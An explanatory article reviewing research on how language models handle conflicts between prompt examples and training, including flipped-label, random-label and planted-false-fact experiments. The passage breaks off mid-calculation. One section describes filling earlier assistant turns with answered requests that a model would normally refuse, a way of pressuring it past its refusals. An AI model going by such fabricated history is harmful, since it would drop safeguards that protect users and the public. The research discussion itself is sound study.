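# How language models respond to conflicting patterns in one context window

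## What does it mean for patterns in one prompt to conflict?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a comma. In Anthropic's Claude models, a token is about 3.5 English characters, according to the company's *Glossary*. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a probability for each token that could come next. Software then picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. A chatbot produces everything it writes by repeating these steps.

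Those probabilities depend on the network's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and on the context window, which is all the text the model can read when it produces its next output. A chat model carries nothing else over from one turn to the next. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* explains that every turn sends the whole window through the model again. The user may have written only a small part of that text. The rest can be a developer's instructions, notes from earlier conversations, search results, documents and the model's own past replies. Parts of this text can conflict with each other or with what the model learned in training, and the model still has to produce a next token.

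Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the network's weights so that it gets better at predicting the next word across a very large body of text. The resulting model holds a great deal of knowledge but, as Anthropic notes, is not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, using methods that include supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the behavior the developers want, and reinforcement learning. In a common form of reinforcement learning, people rank alternative replies, and training makes replies like the higher-ranked ones more likely. Models refuse dangerous requests largely because of post-training. The prior, which results from both stages, is the answer the model would give without any examples in the prompt. For the prompt "This film was a delight. Sentiment:",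 the prior is "positive".

Examples in the prompt can change that answer. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a few worked examples of a task and then a new case to complete. GPT-3 did well on many tasks this way with no change to its weights. This is called in-context learning, and each worked example, usually an input with its output, is called a demonstration or shot. GPT-3's context window held 2,048 tokens, enough for 10 to 100 demonstrations. Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of a million tokens, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, so a prompt can now include thousands of demonstrations, with far more opportunities for them to conflict.

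Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from its demonstrations or just recognizes one from training. Demonstrations that agree with training do little to distinguish these explanations, since both predict the same answers. This is one reason researchers build prompts that contain conflicts.

Most of today's language models are transformers, which are networks built from stacked layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head weights all the earlier tokens and passes on a mixture of their information in those proportions. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" and the latest token is "Mrs", an induction head raises the probability of "Dalloway". If the text had misspelled the name,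 the head would raise the probability of the misspelling.

### Four kinds of conflict

*Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) sorts contradictions about facts into three types, and recent work such as *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) still uses this scheme. In a context-memory conflict, the prompt contradicts knowledge in the model's weights, perhaps because the world has changed since training or because someone has planted misinformation. In an inter-context conflict, parts of the prompt contradict each other. In an intra-memory conflict, the contradiction is entirely within the weights, and the model may answer two wordings of the same question differently. The scheme grew out of research on question answering, so it fits statements of fact best. Long prompts can also contain demonstrations, which convey a task, and past turns, which convey a way of behaving, so a slightly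 different division is more useful for them.

Demonstrations in a prompt can agree with each other but contradict what the model learned in training. For example, a prompt might label "a gripping, beautifully acted story" as negative and "two hours of tedium" as positive, continue this way for thirty reviews, and then ask about "a joy from start to finish". The model's training favors "positive", but the demonstrations favor "negative". *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei et al., 2023) tested models with systematically swapped labels like these, called flipped labels. For comparison, it also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". The model then still has to work out which label goes with which kind of review, but there is no conflict because its training doesn't favor either answer. A plain statement can also contradict training, as when a user gives π a new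 value and then asks a question about π, an example from *Intuitive or Dependent?* (Ying, Cao et al., 2023).

Demonstrations can also contradict one another. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) used invented words to create such conflicts in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*. In one of their prompts, three demonstrations translate "zandolex" as purple and one translates it as blue, and the question is what color a new "zandolex" thing has. The word was not in any model's training data, so the conflict comes entirely from the context. A similar conflict arises in ordinary use when two clerks label the same set of complaints by different rules and someone pastes all the labeled complaints into one prompt.

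A third case is a series of updates to one fact, where only the last is current. The updates seem to contradict each other, but there is a definite right answer. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, give the example of a patient's blood pressure, which is 120 at triage, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge. All three records are true, and they conflict only as answers to what the blood pressure is now, which is 125. Wang and Sun use a term from psychology, proactive interference, to describe earlier material disrupting recall of later material. The rule that the latest entry wins does not apply to every conflict between sources. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) deals with AI agents whose stored memories disagree with their stored procedures, where both have equal authority.

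In the last case, earlier turns show the assistant doing something the model was trained to avoid. Suppose the context window holds a conversation in which the assistant has already answered five requests that a model with its training would normally refuse, and the user now makes a sixth. The earlier replies favor answering, while post-training favors refusing. The model may not have written those replies, since a developer can put any text into the assistant's earlier turns. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested a milder version using an ordinary agent task, trading stocks for a fictional fund with written instructions to maximize profit. A weaker model ran the fund for 30 steps and strayed from that goal, and then a newer model took over with the whole history in its window. That history conflicts with the developer's instructions, and it conflicts with training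 only indirectly, because post-training teaches models to follow such instructions.

Real prompts mix these cases. If an experimenter flips half the labels in a set of film reviews, the demonstrations contradict one another, and the flipped half also contradict what the model learned in training.

### A toy prompt

A small arithmetic prompt shows what a conflict within the context involves. The symbol # stands for an unknown operation:

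3#5→8, 1#0→1, 4#3→12, 3#2→?

The answer is 5 if # means addition and 6 if it means multiplication. The table adds one more possible demonstration, 2#2→4.

| Demonstration | Result if # is addition | Result if # is multiplication | Evidence for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3#5→8 | 8 | 15 | addition |
| 1#0→1 | 1 | 0 | addition |
| 4#3→12 | 7 | 12 | multiplication |
| 2#2→4 | 4 | 4 | neither |

Addition and multiplication both predict 4 for 2#2, so that example doesn't change the odds between them. Such agreement is rare in arithmetic, because a + b = ab rearranges to (a − 1)(b − 1) = 1, and the only whole-number solutions are a = b = 2 and a = b = 0. It must be common in looser tasks such as sorting emails. A prompt with fifty demonstrations may contain only a handful that distinguish one rule from another, and only those are evidence about which rule applies.

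Most of the demonstrations in the toy prompt support the answer 5, since two use addition and one uses multiplication. But the multiplication example comes last, right before the question, so a reader who thinks the rule changed partway through would answer 6. The rule "add when the first number is odd, multiply when it is even" fits every demonstration and also gives 5. The demonstrations therefore contradict one another only if we assume # means one plain operation throughout. Experimenters have to make that kind of assumption to mark answers. Jiao and colleagues, whose hidden-operator task resembles the toy prompt, corrupt one demonstration in a set of four or more and count the majority's rule as correct.

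The task also had to depend on the demonstrations. Without any, the four small models tested picked the right result 32 to 42 percent of the time, close to the rate expected from guessing among three operators. With four consistent demonstrations, they were right 83 to 99 percent of the time. If an ordinary plus sign replaced #, 4+3→12 would contradict both the other demonstrations and what the model had learned about addition, and an answer of 5 could come from either source.

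### How to read the scores

The usual scoring method gives a model a lower score for following demonstrations with flipped labels. Wei and colleagues flip the labels in the demonstrations but mark the model's answers against the true labels. Suppose a model gets 80 percent right with normal demonstrations on a task with two labels. It still gets about 80 percent if it ignores the flipped labels, and about 50 percent if the flipped labels only make it guess. If it follows them every time, this reverses each of its answers and it gets 20 percent. A model that gets 100 percent with normal demonstrations would get 0 if it always followed the flipped labels.

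Accuracy well below 50 percent is therefore a sign that the model can tell good reviews from bad ones. To mislabel four reviews in five when there are only two labels, it must recognize which reviews are good and then give the opposite label. This is override, in which a model follows the demonstrations against its prior. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found it in large models but not in small ones.

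Scores near the middle of the scale are harder to interpret. Suppose a model's normal accuracy is *a* and it follows the flip on a random fraction *f* of the questions. Its score will be (1 − *f*)*a* + *f*(1 − *a*), which is exactly 50 percent for any *a* when *f* is one half. A model that guesses at random therefore gets the same score as one that follows its training on half the questions and the demonstrations on the other half. Distinguishing them requires looking at the individual answers or the probabilities behind them. With 100 test questions, the number Wei and colleagues used for each dataset, a random guesser's score has a standard error of five percentage points, so 46 percent on one dataset does not prove override.

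None of this works with more than two labels, because knowing only that an answer is wrong no longer shows which pattern produced it. Wei and colleagues left a six-label dataset out of the flipping test for that reason. In other cases, the errors can be sorted by type. On the toy prompt, an answer of 6 suggests the model multiplied, while 9 is just a mistake. In the blood-pressure example, 128 would mean the model returned an old reading, and 140 would mean it made one up.

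### What counts as stable

A model's conduct is stable if it stays the same whatever pattern the context shows. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a definition like this to measure how much models shift. They ask a model a question *x* with no other context, let a context *c* build up through debate, reading or research, and then ask the question again. A shift is a change from *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability of answer *y* to the question alone, to *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*), its probability with the context added. They measure shifts both in what the model says and in what it does when it has tools to choose from, since a model might change its stated view of veganism but keep booking the same restaurants.

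Some differences between a model's answers when it is asked twice are due to chance, because models pick their tokens partly at random. According to Anthropic, identical inputs can produce different outputs even with the randomness setting at zero. A fair test of stability therefore repeats each of the two requests many times, with the wording held fixed.

"Whatever pattern" is also a strong condition. No experiment can try every context, so evidence of stability applies only to the contexts tested, and a model may pass in one kind of context and fail in another. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports such a case, measured on models' internal activations in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to their usual assistant character in conversations about coding or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI self-awareness,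 even though no one was trying to break their training.

Stability isn't always desirable. Someone who supplies thirty demonstrations of an odd labeling scheme most likely wants the thirty-first item labeled the same way, and a model that kept to its prior would be useless for the job. Model developers plan for such cases. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command for deciding which instructions apply when those of OpenAI, developers and users conflict. Most of the guidelines in the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behavior, are defaults that OpenAI says users and developers can override only within set boundaries, and stability matters most at those boundaries.

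When the context and a model's training disagree about a fact, whether the model should follow the context depends on which is right. Ying and colleagues score the two cases separately. For questions the model can answer from memory, they measure how often it still answers correctly after reading a misleading passage. For questions it gets wrong from memory, they measure how often it answers correctly after reading a correct passage. A model that always ignored the context would score 100 percent on the first measure and zero on the second, and one that always followed it would score the reverse, so both would average 50 percent.

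## Can examples in the prompt override what a model learned in training?

The dispute over this question began with *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), which gave models 16 demonstrations of a task and replaced each label with a random one from the task's own list. In a sentiment prompt, for example, about half the good reviews were labeled "negative". Across 26 datasets, models scored only 0 to 5 percentage points lower with random labels than with correct ones, and they kept most of the improvement they got from demonstrations.

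The models ranged from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. Min and colleagues also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points on classification tasks but still did better than with no demonstrations. On multiple-choice tasks, it kept 97 percent of the gain from demonstrations. When a task has two labels, making them all wrong is the same as flipping them, so this was already a small flipped-label experiment, and the models' predictions still largely followed what they had learned in training.

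Other changes to the prompt hurt performance more. Replacing the inputs with random sentences lowered most models' scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the models chose among labels in the usual way. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mainly show a model which labels are possible, what kind of text to expect and how to lay out the answer. In their view, the model then matches inputs to labels using what it learned in training. If that explanation were complete, demonstrations could hardly override anything, because the model would barely use the pairings that contradict its training.

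Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, replied that averaging over many datasets had hidden large differences between them. On one hate-speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy differed by about 80 points between prompts with all labels right and prompts with all labels wrong. For each dataset they fitted a straight line,

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × (percentage of labels that are correct),

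and took the slope β₁ as the model's sensitivity to the labels. In their own setup the slope over 17 datasets was about 0.31, which means that going from fully correct labels to half-correct ones would cost about 15 points. Slopes for single datasets ran from slightly below zero to 0.815, and the lowest ones came from tasks that the models could hardly do even with correct labels. A model that is guessing anyway has nothing to lose when the labels become random, so including such tasks makes labels look unimportant.

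Part of the disagreement came from how researchers obtained the models' answers. The usual method compares the probability of each label given the input. Min and colleagues also used a "channel" method, which compares the probability of the input given each label. Yoo and colleagues found that this method makes models less sensitive to wrong labels in the examples.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured the probabilities models gave to labels as well as their accuracy. Accuracy alone misses cases where a model still chooses the right label but is much less sure of it. They tested Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon models of up to 70 billion parameters on nine tasks, with every number of demonstrations from zero to the most that would fit in the context window. When a model did better than chance with correct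 labels, switching to random labels almost always lowered the probability it gave to the right answer. The effect grew with the number of demonstrations and the size of the model. Min and colleagues had used 16 demonstrations and only one model above 20 billion parameters, which helps explain why they saw so little effect from random labels.

Kossen and colleagues also built a task that could not have appeared in any model's training data. They took private messages that two of them had exchanged and asked each model which of the two had written each one. All but one of the models did better than chance, so those models must have learned how the two people write from the labels in the prompt.

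Random labels still do little harm in newer small models, but identical labels sharply reduce accuracy. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave eight demonstrations to six base models (pretrained only) of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, which then had to label short descriptions "dog" or "cat". With a balanced mix of labels in the demonstrations, the models got 51 to 86 percent of the dog descriptions right. When all eight labels were "cat", they got at most 12 percent right. Qwen3-8B fell from 86 percent with balanced labels to 42 percent with seven "cat" labels and one "dog", and to zero with eight "cat" labels. In another test, the labels were five nonsense words, and the models gave "dog" a probability below 0.2 percent.

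This supports part of Min and colleagues' claim, since the models in Liu's tests picked their answers from the labels in the prompt. But it also means that a prompt can easily override a small model's prior when the model only has to repeat a word, though following flipped labels requires more than repetition.

### Flipped labels and the size of the model

Wei and colleagues, whose scoring method the previous section described, flipped labels in six two-label tasks. The tasks were classifying sentiment in film reviews and in financial news, telling subjective sentences from objective ones, and detecting duplicate questions, hate speech, and entailment (whether one sentence follows from another). Each prompt had 32 demonstrations, 16 per label, written as plain inputs and outputs. They raised the share of flipped labels in steps from zero to 100 percent.

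They tested five families of models: GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex from OpenAI, and PaLM and Flan-PaLM from Google. The PaLM models had 8, 62 or 540 billion parameters. Flan-PaLM is the same three models after instruction tuning, which is further training on many tasks phrased as instructions.

With no labels flipped, the larger models were more accurate. As the share of flipped labels rose, the small models' accuracy stayed almost flat, often at or above 50 percent, while the large models' accuracy fell steeply. Accuracy for text-davinci-002, the largest InstructGPT model, fell from 90.3 percent to 22.5 percent. The previous section's formula then gives an *f* of about 0.84, so the model behaved roughly as if it followed the flipped labels on five out of six questions. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31 percent. Wei and colleagues name PaLM-540B, text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002, the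 largest Codex model, as models that can learn a mapping from the prompt alone.

In a two-label task, flipping half the labels makes them random, so the midpoint of each curve repeats the experiment of Min and colleagues. Random labels contradict the prior half the time but offer no other rule to follow, while fully flipped labels offer a reversed rule. A model could therefore ignore random labels and still learn the reversed rule. Asking whether "labels matter", as in the earlier dispute, conflates these two behaviors.

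When every label in the prompt was flipped, the accuracy of all four GPT-3 models, including the one with 175 billion parameters, fell only to chance. Wei and colleagues describe this as removing the prior without overriding it. They class all four models as "small" because they behave alike, which makes the claim that larger models can override their priors partly circular. OpenAI had not published the sizes of its InstructGPT and Codex models, so text-davinci-002's result might be due to its training rather than its size. PaLM is better evidence because its three versions were trained on the same data and differ only in size.

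GPT-3 may have stopped at guessing level because it was weaker at the tasks to begin with. A model that gets 60 percent right with normal labels would only fall to 40 percent if it followed the flipped labels every time. Alternatively, the models may have followed the demonstrations on about half the questions and their training on the rest. Wei and colleagues leave open why larger models gain the ability to follow flipped labels.

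In the test with meaningless labels ("foo" and "bar"), the small models lost far more accuracy than the large ones. On the entailment task, PaLM-8B and PaLM-62B did no better than chance with these labels, while PaLM-540B did much better. A model that cannot learn an arbitrary mapping from examples is unlikely to learn one that goes against its training, which may partly explain why small models struggle with flipped labels. The prior from training is also an obstacle, since the models almost always did worse with flipped labels than with "foo" and "bar".

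Kossen and colleagues disagreed with Wei and colleagues about both the role of model size and how strongly demonstrations can override training. They scored answers against the flipped labels, so a higher score means the model followed the demonstrations more often. They found that their models scored above chance, and they rejected the claim that small models do not change their predictions. But the models remained much less certain with flipped labels than with normal ones, and adding demonstrations eventually stopped narrowing the gap. Telling the models that the labels were flipped helped when there were few demonstrations but made no difference when there were more. The researchers concluded that pretraining leaves a preference that the context cannot fully remove, though they could not test more demonstrations because the prompts had already filled the models' context windows.

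### What instruction tuning and symbol tuning do

Instruction tuning made PaLM worse at following flipped labels. Wei and colleagues report that even with every label in the prompt flipped, no Flan-PaLM model's accuracy on the original labels fell below chance. The tuned models were better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", where Flan-PaLM-8B beat PaLM-8B by 9.6 points. Tuning therefore made the models better at learning a mapping from examples, but also more reliant on the labels' ordinary meaning when they had one.

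This may be true only of Google's method. InstructGPT models are also instruction-tuned, yet one of them, text-davinci-002, showed one of the clearest cases of override in the experiment. Wei and colleagues did not compare InstructGPT with GPT-3, because they could not tell whether instruction tuning was the only difference between the two.

According to *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Wei, Hou and colleagues, 2023), a model can get the answer right in ordinary instruction tuning without using the demonstrations, because the prompt states the task and the labels have their usual meanings. For symbol tuning, the researchers built training prompts from 22 datasets, removed the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary ones from a pool of about 30,000 numbers, letter combinations and words. The model could then work out the task only by comparing the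 demonstrations. Training Flan-PaLM-540B this way took only 1,000 steps, or about six hours on 512 chips.

No training prompt contained flipped labels. The researchers then tested the models with flipped labels on two-label datasets not used in either kind of tuning, with four demonstrations per label. They too scored answers against the flipped labels. Before symbol tuning, the Flan-PaLM models scored far below chance because they kept giving the true labels. Symbol tuning raised the average score by 26.5 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, 33.7 for the 62-billion one and 34.0 for the 540-billion one.

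These gains are large, but they started from a low level. On average, the tuned models still did not score significantly better than random guessing, which means they lost the prior without adopting the reversed labels. They scored well above chance on a few datasets, though, including the one with subjective and objective sentences. The tuned models matched or beat the original PaLM models, so symbol tuning roughly undid the loss from instruction tuning. On tasks with ordinary labels, the smallest model lost 6 to 7 points and the larger models gained a little.

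### Eight flipped examples in small models

The more recent *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight downloadable models of 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight classification tasks, with one, two, four or eight demonstrations. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the true labels on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews.

| Model | No demonstrations | 8 correct | 1 flipped | 4 flipped | 8 flipped |
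|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 90.5 | 91.9 | 78.5 | 66.4 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.4 | 92.5 | 86.6 | 68.6 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 63.8 | 90.7 | 76.1 | 68.0 | 55.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 84.2 | 91.8 | 87.3 | 80.7 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 64.7 | 52.1 |
| Gemma-3-1B, instruction-tuned | 48.9 | 84.2 | 84.0 | 73.5 | 66.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B, instruction-tuned | 94.1 | 90.7 | 87.0 | 84.8 | 81.6 |
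| Gemma-3-12B, instruction-tuned | 89.6 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 73.0 | 63.0 |

With eight flipped examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct falls to 47.4 percent here and to 48.4 percent on IMDB, a set of longer film reviews. On these two datasets, the demonstrations erase the model's prior but don't reverse it. The two weakest models behave differently. Gemma-3-1B rises from 48.9 to 84.0 percent after a single demonstration with the wrong label, which fits the view of Min and colleagues that a model can learn what kind of answer to give even from a wrong label.

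Krishna Kumar's headline result is that the "semantic override rate" was exactly zero for every model and task, and he concludes that few-shot prompts cannot override the meaning of labels in models of this size. But the rate would be zero for any model whatsoever. Write *y* for the true label of a text, φ(*y*) for the label that the flipped demonstrations assign to it, and *ŷ* for the model's answer. The override rate is

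P(*ŷ* = *y* and *ŷ* = φ(*y*)).

For a good review, *y* is positive and φ(*y*) is negative, so an answer would have to be both positive and negative to count. A model would score zero whether it always followed the flipped labels or guessed at random. The same is true of the tasks with three or four labels, because the experiment shifted every label to the next one, leaving none in place. The 320 zeros in the paper follow from how the score is defined and carry no information about the models.

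The paper also reports the share of answers that match the flipped label, P(*ŷ* = φ(*y*)), which is the useful number here. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it is 52.6 percent on SST-2 and 51.6 percent on IMDB. With two labels, this share equals 100 minus the accuracy given in the table.

On this reading, the results contradict the paper's conclusion. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B falls to 37.4 percent on SST-2 and 41.1 percent on IMDB, and Mistral-7B-Instruct falls to 37.0 percent on IMDB after scoring 93.4 percent with no demonstrations. These are partial overrides in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The base Llama model also falls further than its instruction-tuned version on both datasets, as PaLM did compared with Flan-PaLM.

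Some models also score below 50 percent on the hate-speech task, but this is weaker evidence that the examples override training. Qwen2.5-7B scores 36.4 percent with eight flipped examples, but it scored only 41.3 percent with none, so it had little prior to override.

The prompts also worked against the flip. Each one opened with an instruction to classify the review's sentiment as positive or negative, and a model that followed this literally would ignore the flipped examples. Wei and colleagues gave no such instruction and used 32 demonstrations instead of eight. In Krishna Kumar's table, most of the models were still losing accuracy quickly between four and eight flipped examples, so there is no reason to think the effect ends at eight.

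### More demonstrations

*Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested prompts with hundreds of examples. According to Liu and Krishna Kumar's summary, that many examples can overcome biases from training, though smaller models still have trouble reversing their labels. One of the paper's tests swapped the labels (positive, negative or neutral) on sentences from financial news.

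*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) used the same test and measured the probability a model assigns to the flipped label. The model eventually flipped its answers, but this took many more demonstrations than getting it to adopt a persona. A formula for how evidence accumulates across demonstrations predicted the probabilities with a correlation of 0.96.

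In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a model detecting illicit promotion relied mostly on what the label words mean when it had fewer than 16 demonstrations, and began to learn mainly from how the demonstrations paired inputs with labels when it had more. If that holds more widely, an experiment with eight demonstrations would miss the shift. The number must depend on the task and the model, though, since Llama-3.1-8B had already gone well past the halfway mark on SST-2 with eight.

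Even very small models shift toward flipped labels when the demonstrations in the prompt use them. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) gave seven models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters up to 32 demonstrations and scored them against the flipped labels. Every model scored higher with demonstrations than without, and the researchers take this as evidence that all seven can learn associations absent from the training data.

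On a two-label task, a model that starts at 20 percent accuracy on flipped labels could gain 25 points and still be below chance. Such a gain shows that the demonstrations weakened the prior, but we need the final score to know whether they overrode it.

Fine-tuning can help when examples in the prompt don't override what a model learned in training. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) used a task called Navigate, in which the model reads a series of steps and says whether they lead back to the starting point. In the flipped version, "No" means that they do. In-context learning alone did very badly on this version, while methods that also fine-tuned the model on examples did significantly better.

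### False facts planted in the prompt

Repeating a false fact from the prompt is a simpler task for a model than following flipped labels. If a prompt contains the statement that the capital of Australia is Sydney, followed by a question about the capital, the model only has to copy the wrong answer. To follow flipped labels, it has to work out the right answer and then reverse it.

Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, tested this with 111 facts. About half were national capitals, and most of the rest were chemical symbols, currencies, authors and painters. They placed a false version of each fact among unrelated true statements, in a text of 9 or 31 lines, and then asked about the fact. They tried three positions for the false statement at each text length, which made 666 prompts.

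Sadi and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether attention is responsible for the copying. Pythia is a family of transformers, which use attention. Mamba is a family of state-space models, which have no attention and instead carry forward a running summary of the text. Both families were trained on the same text and use the same tokens, so the team could compare them in pairs of about equal size.

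| Approximate size | Pythia repeats the false fact (of 666) | Mamba repeats the false fact (of 666) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion | 646 | 427 |
| 0.8 to 1 billion | 653 | 542 |
| 1.4 billion | 648 | 186 |
| 2.8 billion | 650 | 566 |

Pythia almost always repeated a false statement from the prompt, even about facts it had learned in training. For the largest Pythia and Mamba models, Sadi and colleagues separately examined prompts that used the longer texts and covered facts both models had answered correctly without any text. Pythia repeated the false version on 264 of these 279 prompts, and Mamba did so on 210. Four other transformers, from the Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2 families, repeated it even more often than Pythia.

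To check whether Mamba had simply missed the false statement, the researchers planted true statements about facts that the models did not know. The 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba repeated 7 of 8 in the longer texts, so it could read a planted line, although eight is a small sample. It may still have read the line less reliably when it had already learned an answer. The two model families differ in more than attention, and Mamba's resistance varies with size in no clear pattern, so the comparison doesn't prove that attention alone causes the copying. All of these were base models with at most about 3 billion parameters.

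The prompts also make the copying less surprising. Each text came after two worked examples with invented facts, which instructed the model to answer only from the text, so a model that repeated "Sydney" was following the instructions.

*Memory vs. Context?*, by Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, used prompts without that request. A typical prompt contains the statement that the capital of Poland is London, followed by a question about what the capital of Poland is. Fouilhé and colleagues made 47,299 such prompts, covering 218 countries, and added five other kinds of fact, such as who wrote a book or founded a company. They tested 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, with up to 32 billion parameters.

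In Fouilhé and colleagues' test, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model gave the false capital only 29 percent of the time when the prompt contained one copy of the false sentence. The same model repeated 98 percent of the false facts in Sadi and colleagues' test. With two copies in the prompt, every Pythia model from 160 million to 12 billion parameters favored the false capital in 85 to 97 percent of cases. Four or eight copies added little. Fouilhé and colleagues tried repetition only on Pythia, so other model families may respond differently.

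Supporting detail had a more general effect. All 31 models gave the false answer more often, by a median of 19 points, when the one-sentence claim was replaced with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens elaborating on it.

The smallest models seem to copy from the prompt largely regardless of what the sentence means. Fouilhé and colleagues changed the statement to say that the capital is *not* London. The 160-million-parameter Pythia still favored the named city about as often as before. In the 12-billion-parameter version, the same change cut the share of false answers by 42 percentage points.

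Larger models were more likely to stick to what they had memorized, the reverse of what Wei and colleagues found with labels. Across the 31 models, the rank correlation between size and giving the memorized answer was 0.48 for capitals and about 0.8 for athletes' sports and for authors. Some of this is because smaller models hadn't learned the answers. The Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't name any of the books' authors even when the prompt contained no false statement. That can't fully explain the result for capitals, because models with 1.4 billion parameters or more recalled those at least 85 percent of the time.

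The two findings about size are compatible because the tests demand different things. Small models mostly lack the ability to follow flipped labels. Even a tiny model can copy a name from the prompt, but a larger model has a better-established memory that competes with the prompt. So there is no general rule that larger models follow the context more or less than smaller ones.

The wording of the question can matter more than any of this. When the prompt contained a false capital, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model never gave the memorized one in the question-and-answer format. With the same false statement but a prompt ending in "Of course, the capital of Poland is", it gave the memorized answer 95 percent of the time. A figure for how often a model repeats false facts therefore applies only to that model and that way of asking, and a change of wording can produce a much larger gap than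 the one between the two studies of planted facts.

### Frontier and reasoning models

Nobody seems to have published a flipped-label test of a frontier model from 2025 or 2026, or of a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Most of the evidence on labels comes from models released by 2023 and small open models released since then. Kossen and colleagues excluded models trained with human feedback.

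The planted-fact experiments included some reasoning models but did not test them under normal conditions. Fouilhé and colleagues limited every model's answer to ten tokens, so the reasoning versions of Ministral-3 had no room to reason. They also gave all the models plain text without the markers that normally separate a user's turn from the assistant's. Chat format can affect the results. In Liu's experiments with identical labels, using it greatly reduced the effect in one instruction-tuned Llama model, though the reduction varied across model families.

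The closest thing to a test with reasoning uses images. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 models on the colors or numbers of things in images that contradict ordinary knowledge. In the counting task, the models without demonstrations often gave the correct answer a probability near zero because it conflicted with what they had learned. With 16 demonstrations, that probability rose sharply, while answers about ordinary images hardly changed. The experiment also compared the models with and without their thinking mode, with the expectation that reasoning in text would help little on visual tasks.

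In this case, demonstrations overcame a prior in recent models with up to 32 billion parameters. But they encouraged the model to rely on the image, which showed the correct answer, whereas flipped labels contradict everything in the review.

A frontier model's behavior on flipped labels is hard to predict. If the trend in PaLM continued, the model would pick up a flipped rule from a few dozen examples, and today's context windows have room for far more. Heavier post-training might make it less likely to follow the flipped labels, as instruction tuning did in Flan-PaLM. A reasoning model could also infer that the labels were swapped by mistake and answer with the true label. The usual scoring would count that as a failure to override the prior, even though the model had identified the flipped rule.

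## What does a model do when the examples contradict one another?

Demonstrations in a prompt can contradict one another. This differs from flipping every label, which leaves the demonstrations consistent with one another and in conflict only with the model's training. Suppose a prompt has eight demonstrations of an unknown operation #. Seven use addition, as in 3#5→8 and 9#4→13, and one uses multiplication, 7#2→14. If the question is 6#3, addition gives 9 and multiplication gives 18. Because # has no fixed meaning, training favors neither answer, so the model has only the demonstrations to go on.

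A model could follow the majority and answer 9 every time. It could also match the proportions, giving 9 a probability of 7/8 and 18 a probability of 1/8. Or it could apply the rule of a single demonstration, such as the first or the last, and ignore the rest. If that demonstration uses multiplication, the model would answer 18 even though the other seven examples support 9.

An answer of 9 is compatible with all of these policies. Repeating the question may not distinguish them either, because a model that copies the rule of a randomly chosen demonstration will answer 18 in one run out of eight, as often as a model that matches the proportions. Researchers can learn more by reading the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, or by moving the odd example to see whether its position affects the answer.

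### Which policy is right?

That depends on how the odd example got into the prompt. Suppose two clerks label complaints by different rules, one handles seven complaints in eight, and the next complaint comes from the same pile. The model should then give the busier clerk's rule a probability of 87.5 percent. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) includes a similar setting, based on a textbook problem in which someone draws balls from an urn, puts each one back, and estimates the share of each type. After only eight draws, seven of one type and one of the other, the best estimate of the first type's share is (7 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 80 percent, if every possible share was equally likely beforehand.

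Pretraining rewards probabilities that match the mixture of answers, because it scores the probability a model gave to the token that actually came next. But a user usually wants one answer, and the majority answer is then a better choice than a random draw from the matched probabilities, even when the next item comes from the same mixture. If 9 is the answer in 7/8 of cases, a model that always answers 9 will be right 87.5 percent of the time, while a model that draws at random will be right with probability (7/8)² + (1/8)², or about 78 percent.

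If the odd example is a mistake, the probabilities should be lopsided too. Assume that one rule holds throughout and that each demonstration has a 10 percent chance of showing the other rule's result by accident. Addition then needs one accident to explain the prompt and multiplication needs seven, so the odds in favor of addition are

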